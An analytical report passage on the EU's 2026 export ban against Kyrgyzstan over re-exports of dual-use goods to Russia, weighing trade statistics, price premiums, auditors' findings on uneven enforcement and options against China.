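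The ban does not cover integrated circuits. Companies can still legally export goods under all four tier 1 codes, which the coalition considers most important to Russian weapons, to Kyrgyzstan. The German distributor can keep selling processors to Bishkek, as long as the contract contains the no re-export clause and the distributor has assessed the risk. The Council explained why the two banned goods are useful to Russia's army but not why it left out chips. It may have thought a European ban on chips would achieve less, since traders can also buy them from warehouses in Asia, whereas a German or Italian machining centre is harder to replace.

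The ban is simple to enforce for the goods it covers. A German customs officer only has to read the code and the destination on the export declaration. The officer doesn't need to know who owns the buyer or what the buyer has promised, so setting up a new company in Bishkek doesn't get around the ban. But the ban also stops genuine Kyrgyz workshops from buying European machining centres and Kyrgyz internet providers from buying European routers.

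Traders can still get around the ban. A buyer can open a company in Kazakhstan or Armenia, where the ban doesn't apply, and send the machine on to Russia without crossing a customs border (as long as Armenia remains in the union on its present terms). A dishonest exporter can declare a machining centre as some other machine. The ban also doesn't cover similar goods made and sold outside the EU.

### What the percentages mean

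The EU bases its case mainly on two figures for the first ten months of 2025. EU exports of Common High Priority goods to Kyrgyzstan were almost 800% higher than before the invasion, according to the Council of the European Union, and Kyrgyz exports of those goods to Russia were 1,200% higher.

Press accounts disagree about which goods these figures cover. RFE/RL, working from the draft, applied them to the two goods the EU planned to ban, while Thompson and Goedemans wrote more loosely of dual-use goods or technologies. The adopted text applies both figures to "CHP items", meaning the whole list. It gives no separate figures for machining centres or network equipment, so it doesn't show whether trade in those two goods had grown more than trade in chips.

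An increase of almost 800% means that trade reached a little less than nine times its old level, and an increase of 1,200% means that it reached thirteen times. The percentages don't show how much trade there was to begin with. If EU companies used to sell Kyrgyzstan €1 million of listed goods in ten months, and Kyrgyz companies used to sell Russia €100,000, the EU's percentages would imply just under €9 million of European exports and €1.3 million of Kyrgyz sales to Russia. European exports would have grown by almost €8 million, but recorded Kyrgyz sales to Russia by only €1.2 million. With different starting values, the two increases could be equal in euros.

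The customs union also makes Kyrgyz exports to Russia hard to track. The Council refers only to "available trade data", and the true increase could be larger than the reported figure if some resales went unrecorded.

### Kyrgyzstan's reply

Amangeldiev mainly objects that percentages mislead when starting volumes are very low. He has a point, because a country whose purchases rose from 10 machines before the war to 90 last year has the same growth rate as one that went from 1,000 to 9,000. Some of the growth may also come from buyers who now order directly instead of through Russian dealers.

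This explains the growth in imports better than the growth in exports. If Kyrgyz workshops and internet providers were keeping the goods, there would be no reason for Kyrgyz sales of them to Russia to grow thirteenfold. Low volumes are also less reassuring for machining centres than for most goods, since a single machine can make weapon parts for years. The objection does show that the EU should have published the values along with the percentages, so that outsiders could judge how much the Kyrgyz route matters to Russia.

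Kyrgyzstan's foreign ministry complained instead that the EU had ignored its position. In a statement on 27 April, it said that Kyrgyzstan had held regular talks with the EU and supplied all the documents the Commission asked for, according to Fergana. It called for "depoliticized dialogue" and for both sides to carry out what they had agreed in negotiations. The EU does not deny that the talks took place, but says they did not lead to sufficient controls. Neither side has set out in detail what the EU requested and what Kyrgyzstan then did, so it is hard to say how far Kyrgyzstan fell short.

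"Double standards" is Fergana's phrase for the ministry's position, but Kyrgyz leaders do make similar arguments. Japarov has repeatedly pointed out that Europe and the United States still trade with Russia, though much less than before. The argument would be stronger if it compared Kyrgyzstan with other transit countries. In February 2026, researchers at the Ifo Institute in Munich found that Türkiye is the leading route for European military goods on their way to Russia, Thompson reports, yet the EU has not used the tool there. Re-exports are easier to identify in a small economy like Kyrgyzstan's, where a jump in imports stands out. The EU also risks much less by offending Kyrgyzstan than by offending Türkiye.

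Losing European machining centres and routers probably won't hurt the Kyrgyz economy much. Officials and economists there worry more about the country's reputation. Amangeldiev told the Financial Times that the ban would damage Kyrgyzstan's image and that the government was ready to challenge it in court. The Kyrgyz economist Marat Musuraliev warned in RFE/RL that investors would think "seven times" before investing in the country, and that getting out from under sanctions would be much harder than falling under them. To have the ban lifted, Kyrgyzstan would probably have to show over a long period that re-exports had stopped, which is difficult when the goods leave without customs records.

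The EU did show that banks can get off its sanctions list. The package that imposed the ban also removed three Tajik banks, while adding two Kyrgyz banks, Keremet and Capital Bank of Central Asia.

### Since the ban

On 9 June the EU held a full-day seminar in Bishkek for Kyrgyz companies, banks, logistics operators and crypto businesses. According to Bland, the agenda covered financial restrictions, controls on dual-use goods, penalties and suspicious trade flows. The Kyrgyz Chamber of Commerce and Industry said it expected trainers from the Commission, member states and private companies. A seminar can help freight forwarders who don't realise that a shipment of routers is a problem, but it will do little to stop traders who set up companies to re-export them.

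Three days later the economist Robin Brooks published charts of European exports to Kyrgyzstan. Brooks (2026), in *The Madness of EU Transshipments to Russia*, concluded that exports from Germany and Italy were continuing "unabated", while Poland and Lithuania had largely shut theirs down. The charts cannot show whether the ban is working, because they cover all goods, including many that the EU never banned, and because official trade data usually appear months late, so the charts can include little or nothing from after April.

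Brooks also found that the four countries reported more exports to Kyrgyzstan than Kyrgyzstan recorded as imports from them. He infers that most of the goods go straight to Russia and that Kyrgyzstan is listed as the destination only on paper. Trade statistics from two countries rarely match even without fraud, partly because importers often record a good's country of origin while exporters record its destination. But if Brooks is right about even a good part of the gap, better Kyrgyz customs checks would not catch those goods, because they never reach Kyrgyzstan. European customs officers would have to stop them on the way out, as an export ban requires. According to Brooks, Poland and Lithuania did this before the EU had imposed any ban.

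Monthly figures for European exports under the two banned codes would be a useful test of the ban. Exports to Kyrgyzstan under both codes should have fallen to almost nothing after April. If exports of the same goods to Kazakhstan, Armenia or Uzbekistan then rose by a similar amount, the trade probably moved there instead of stopping.

Japarov discussed sanctions with European Council President António Costa at the UN General Assembly in New York in September, according to K-News's *Садыр Жапаров обсудил вопрос санкций с президентом Европейского совета* (2026). Two months later, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called third countries that help Russia evade sanctions "a major focus" of the proposed 22nd package (Anadolu Agency's *European Commission presents latest sanctions package against Russia* (2026)). The package's crypto measures would again target Kyrgyzstan as a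 country, adding it to a list that the EU has so far left empty, according to BlackSeaNews's *ЄС готує «удар» по схемі обходу Росією санкцій через Киргизстан* (2026).

The Kyrgyz foreign minister, Jeenbek Kulubaev, raised the dispute at a meeting of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in Lugano in early December. He argued that countries imposing sanctions should respect international law and consider the economic and social harm to third countries, according to Vecherniy Bishkek's *Кулубаев озвучил позицию Кыргызстана по санкциям на заседании ОБСЕ* (2026). Kyrgyzstan will be able to make the same argument at the UN Security Council, where it begins a two-year term in January 2027.

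## Judging the effect: trade data, prices and the EU audit

The harm to third countries is easier to defend if the pressure keeps war-critical goods out of Russia. This is hard to check without official Russian customs data. Researchers used to work with unofficially obtained records of individual Russian shipments, but Risinger and colleagues consider those records incomplete after 2023.

### How analysts infer re-export

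To find re-exports through a transit state, analysts compare what the coalition sells to that state with what the state sells to Russia under the same customs code. Here are some invented figures for processors, in millions of euros:

| Flow | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EU exports to Kyrgyzstan | 1 | 11 |
| Chinese exports to Kyrgyzstan | 1 | 11 |
| Kyrgyz exports to Russia | 0 | 10 |

If Kyrgyzstan makes no processors, any that its traders sell to Russia must be re-exports. But if European exports to Kyrgyzstan, Chinese exports to Kyrgyzstan and Kyrgyz exports to Russia all rise by €10 million, the trade data can't show where the re-exported processors came from. Traders may have sold Russia the Chinese processors, the European ones or a mixture, while Kyrgyz factories used the rest. Markups add to the uncertainty, because a trader who doubles the price needs only €5 million of imports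 to make €10 million of sales.

A matching rise is therefore good evidence that a country has become a transit point, but weaker evidence of whose goods pass through it. It also can't show whether the final buyer makes missiles or washing machines.

The lack of a match doesn't prove that a country isn't re-exporting chips either. Trade within the EAEU requires no customs declarations, so statisticians there rely largely on what traders report, and a trader who fears being blacklisted by the US has good reason to leave out a sale. Goods that are driven straight to Russia with Kyrgyzstan listed as their destination won't appear in Kyrgyz statistics at all.

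### What is missing

Kazakhstan's figures end in February 2024, so nobody can use them to check whether Kazakh re-exports fell after the United States began threatening foreign banks. Vietnam's figures end in December 2023. The United Arab Emirates does not publish product-level trade data, although an earlier KSE investigation found that it supplied about 5% of Russia's listed goods in 2023.

Risinger and colleagues estimate that their data cover 97–98% of Russia's imports. But they checked this figure against imports of all goods, and coverage of listed goods is probably lower, given the Emirates' share alone. When they compared reported exports with Russian shipment records, they found a shortfall too big for shipping costs to explain. China and Hong Kong seem to account for a good part of it. They conclude that their analysis systematically undercounts evasion.

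This could exaggerate the success of the controls. Russia's suppliers had little reason to hide sales in 2021 and have a strong one now, so some of the apparent fall in trade may be a fall in reporting. Underreporting is unlikely to explain all of it, though. If reported trade has dropped by more than half, total trade could match its old level only if the additional hidden trade were larger than all the trade still reported.

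### How much Russia still buys

The first of the KSE tracker's two 2026 editions uses Chinese customs data to fill gaps in the UN's trade data, and the second adds Taiwanese data and an analysis of prices.

Russia's imports of listed goods fell to well under half their pre-war average right after the invasion. Chinese sales picked up by late 2022, but the total value of listed imports stayed below half its pre-war level for an extended period and has not fully recovered. The fall is more impressive because Russian arms factories need more of these goods than they did in 2021.

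China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to about 75%, but a larger share didn't always mean larger sales. Its share of Russia's imported parts for transmission, radar and display equipment rose from 39% before the war to 81% in 2025 because other suppliers dropped out, while the value of its own sales fell by more than half. China did replace nearly all of the coalition's former sales of static converters, which change electrical current from one form to another.

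Chips have been harder to replace. Russia used to get most of its tier 1 chips from the Netherlands, and Dutch sales jumped from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, seemingly because Russia was stockpiling. Chinese sellers have not filled the gap in processors or "other integrated circuits", but Hong Kong took over much of the supply of both, especially the latter. Hong Kong mostly resells chips, so Risinger and colleagues think some of these are probably Western products sold at a markup.

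In the first edition, Hong Kong's monthly tier 1 sales were too small to replace even the lost Dutch trade, and its share of all listed goods had not risen meaningfully during the war, so it does not appear to be an easy way around the controls.

The controls have worked worst for mechanical parts and machine tools. Russia replaced Western bearings, optics and similar tier 3.B goods mainly by buying from Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and probably imports almost as much as before. Malaysia's sales later fell from $20 million in August 2024 to under $1 million in most months of 2025. Computer-controlled machine tools are the only tier in which Russia's imports have grown, which is a serious weakness because the machines last a long time.

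### What the prices show

If export controls make goods harder to get, Russia should pay more for them. Risinger and colleagues calculated the monthly price Russia paid per item for each code and divided it by what other buyers paid. They capped extreme prices, which are common in trade statistics, and gave more weight to goods sold in larger numbers.

Russia's premium on Chinese goods reached roughly 300% in 2025, but its premium across all suppliers stayed below 50% for most of the war, even though three quarters of the goods come from China. The first figure compares Russia's price with what China's other customers pay, while the second compares it with the average world price. Suppose China sells a bearing to most customers for $1 and to Russia for $4, while the world average is $3. Russia pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world average. The overall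 premium is also lower because Russia bought tier 2 goods from its other suppliers at a discount and paid them hardly any premium on tier 3.A goods, and these two tiers have the highest value.

The world price is the better guide to how much the controls cost Russia, and by that measure the burden looks moderate. The 300% figure is more a measure of Chinese sellers' bargaining power, which is highest where Russia has few alternatives, as with machine tools, and lowest in tiers 1 and 2.

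Sanctions do not fully explain either figure. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better products or smaller quantities. The codes are also so broad that a Russian factory ordering an expensive machining centre will seem to pay a premium over a foreign workshop ordering a basic one. The calculation covers only trade recorded with item counts, about 76% of the total by value, and the Chinese series ends in August 2025. The overall premium seems to have fallen recently, and the researchers have not yet explained why.

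Even a large premium may not slow weapons production, because a missile maker will pay $40 for a $10 chip if the missile can't fly without it. The price data are more useful when combined with the trade data. Russia spent less than half as much as before the war and generally paid more than the world price, so the quantity it received probably fell by even more than the value.

### How large is the customs union route?

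Risinger and colleagues found "little evidence" that coalition countries had diverted their old Russian trade through the EAEU on a large scale. Exports to the other members mostly did not grow by roughly as much as exports to Russia fell, as they should have if traders had rerouted the goods.

Network equipment under code 8517.62 is the clearest exception. It accounts for almost all the growth in tier 2 exports to the other EAEU members, and Sweden, the United States and Latvia drove the increase. Exports from the Netherlands, Russia's main supplier of this equipment before the war, show no such pattern. The EU's April 2026 export ban covers the code only for Kyrgyzstan. Kazakhstan, however, is the most common destination in the suspected schemes KSE researchers describe.

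In November 2026, the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reached a more worrying conclusion in *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026), its review of how the European Commission has supported and monitored the sanctions. For selected high-priority goods, EU exports to countries such as Armenia, Kazakhstan and Türkiye rose along with those countries' trade with Russia and Belarus, according to The Brussels Times' *Too late, too narrow* (2026).

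Brooks goes much further, arguing that German and Italian companies send goods to Russia through every country in Central Asia and the Caucasus and, most importantly, through Türkiye. He says German car exports to Russia have not fallen at all when all these routes are counted. He considers this a political choice, because the German and Italian governments know about the trade and could end it with "a few phone calls".

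These three accounts measure different things:

| Source | Goods | Period | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risinger and colleagues | The 50 listed codes | From before the war to late 2025 | Coalition exports to Russia and to the other EAEU members |
| European Court of Auditors | Selected high-priority goods | February 2022 to end of 2025 | EU exports to selected countries, and those countries' trade with Russia and Belarus |
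| Brooks | All goods | From before the war to the latest data in June 2026 | EU exports to Kyrgyzstan and the imports Kyrgyzstan records |

This explains most of the disagreement. Trade in a few goods through Armenia can grow tenfold, which the auditors' method would detect, and still be tiny next to the trade that Russia lost. The EU's percentages for Kyrgyzstan also don't show how large the trade is compared with that loss. A huge trade in cars would support Brooks but would not be evidence about chips. Türkiye, which Brooks considers the most important route, is outside the EAEU.

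Brooks's suspicion that many goods never reach Kyrgyzstan is also compatible with the KSE result. Risinger and colleagues use the destination that the exporter declares, so a router sent straight to Russia on Kyrgyz paperwork would still count as an export to the EAEU. Their method would miss it only if the exporter also declared the wrong code or named a country outside the union. (Brooks supports his suspicion by pointing out that the drive from Western Europe to Kyrgyzstan includes a long stretch of Russia. That is true of the usual road, but lorries can also take a ferry across the Caspian Sea.)

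The accounts conflict over which countries are to blame. Brooks praises the United States for clamping down from the start, calls the Nordic countries "exemplary" and says that Poland and the Baltic states stopped the trade soon after it began. In the KSE data, Poland, the Baltic states, Finland and Sweden were among the most likely to redirect listed goods to the EAEU. For Poland and the Baltic states, the accounts could both be right if the trade surged early and was then stopped. KSE also compares shares of each country's exports, and a small share of Germany's can be worth more than a large share of Latvia's. But Brooks's praise for Sweden and the United States is hard to reconcile with their role in the network equipment trade. The KSE evidence should count for more here because it covers the goods that matter most to Russian weapons.

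The customs union is probably a minor route for listed goods from the coalition, apart from a few product codes. It could still matter militarily, since a million dollars' worth of cheap chips is enough for many drones. Kazakhstan's sales of mechanical parts also call for caution, because Russia relied on them more after the invasion and the data stop in early 2024. The KSE and audit figures, like Brooks's charts, end before the ban on Kyrgyzstan began, so they can't be used to judge its effect.

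### Weak points inside the EU

The auditors visited authorities in Bulgaria, Germany, Latvia, the Netherlands and Poland, and made a fact-finding trip to the United Kingdom. They found that the sanctions had largely stopped direct EU exports of the goods Russia's military needs most. Total EU goods trade with Russia fell from €253 billion in 2021 to €58 billion in 2025. The auditors' main criticism was uneven enforcement.

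EU countries share one set of sanctions but run their own customs services, so exporters can choose the border with the weakest checks, which the auditors call "forum shopping". The Brussels Times reports that customs officers in the Baltic states ask for more documents than those in Italy and Bulgaria. In one case, Polish officers stopped a cargo that Italy had cleared for Russia without a separate export licence. They cancelled the export declaration and sent the cargo back to Italy, which approved the export again, and the cargo left by sea. This account comes from Vesti's summary of a report on the news site EU Perspectives. Vesti is a Russian state outlet with an obvious interest in making the EU look divided, but *Gestoppt in Polen, durchgewunken in Italien* ("Stopped in Poland, waved through in Italy"; Hess, 2026) describes the same pattern in the Swiss press.

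Eero Heinäluoma, a member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to publish each country's inspection results regularly. According to Vesti, a Commission official objected that publicity could help evaders. That is possible, but professional smugglers probably already know which ports have the weakest checks, while voters and honest exporters mostly don't.

Some goods never cross an EU border. In what the auditors call "false backfilling", a European company's subsidiary makes the banned goods in a third country, and they go to Russia from there. The Brussels Times cites research from the Kyiv School of Economics that 44% of goods exported to Russia from countries without sanctions came from subsidiaries of Western companies. The figure presumably covers only restricted goods. Goods made this way don't show up in EU export statistics, and an EU export ban on a transit country wouldn't stop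 them.

The auditors also explain why the EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, had little to bargain with in Bishkek. He could warn Kyrgyzstan about the consequences of continuing the trade, but his mandate is limited and he can't offer governments financial incentives. The Swedish diplomat Lars Danielsson will replace him on 6 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU revamps sanctions strategy with new office and envoy for enforcement* (2026). Eight days after the auditors presented their report, the Commission also announced an EU Sanctions Office, due to start in January 2027, to give national authorities faster guidance and better data. National customs officers will presumably still carry out the checks, so the office can reduce forum shopping only if they follow its advice.

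The Commission has other evidence that it could make better use of. It received 2,600 whistleblower reports of possible sanctions violations and passed on only about 10% to national authorities or the EU's diplomatic service. The national authorities don't have to tell the Commission what they did with the reports they receive.

A Commission analysis found EU parts in recently made Russian missiles and drones. This is strong evidence that the controls have not cut Russia off, but it doesn't show how many parts still get through or by which route. A missile built in 2025 could contain a chip that Russia stockpiled in December 2021. The production date printed on many chips would help rule that out.

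Mihails Kozlovs, who led the audit, said his team could not tell from the available data what full and consistent enforcement would have achieved. The auditors want the Commission to improve its assessment, which lacks clearly defined criteria for judging the sanctions' economic impact.

### Whether the EU could act against China

China supplies far more listed goods than the whole customs union, so an obvious next step would be to use the EU's anti-circumvention tool against China. Analysts discussed the idea at a briefing by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, according to UK Defence Journal.

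Mihkel Märtens, who wrote the CEPA report behind the briefing, thinks EU policy has already changed a lot. Five years ago, he said, sanctions officials "would have just laughed" at the idea of the EU adopting anything like secondary sanctions. Now each package lists dozens of companies in third countries, and the Kyrgyz ban broke another taboo by restricting exports to a whole country. EU sanctions can also hurt large Chinese companies. After the EU sanctioned two big refiners of Russian oil, Liaoyang Petrochemical and Shandong Yulong Petrochemical, in late 2025, their non-Russian suppliers cut ties with them.

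The case against a country-wide ban is partly political. Kyrgyzstan has little leverage over the EU, but China is one of the EU's largest trading partners and could retaliate.

There is also a practical objection, which gets less attention. The tool covers only EU exports, so it would not affect static converters or machine tools made in China. It might catch some European chips on their way through Hong Kong, but many of the chips sold there come from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. China also buys so many listed goods from the coalition that, according to Risinger and colleagues, re-exports to Russia would be impossible to detect in the totals. A ban would therefore block a great deal of legitimate trade.

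Sanctions on individual Chinese companies look more promising, at least against manufacturers. A machine tool maker with a factory and customers in Europe has a lot to lose, as the refiners did, although Russia's willingness to pay about four times the usual price gives the company a reason to take the risk. A small chip trader in Hong Kong has much less to lose and, like the trading company in Bishkek, can reopen under another name.
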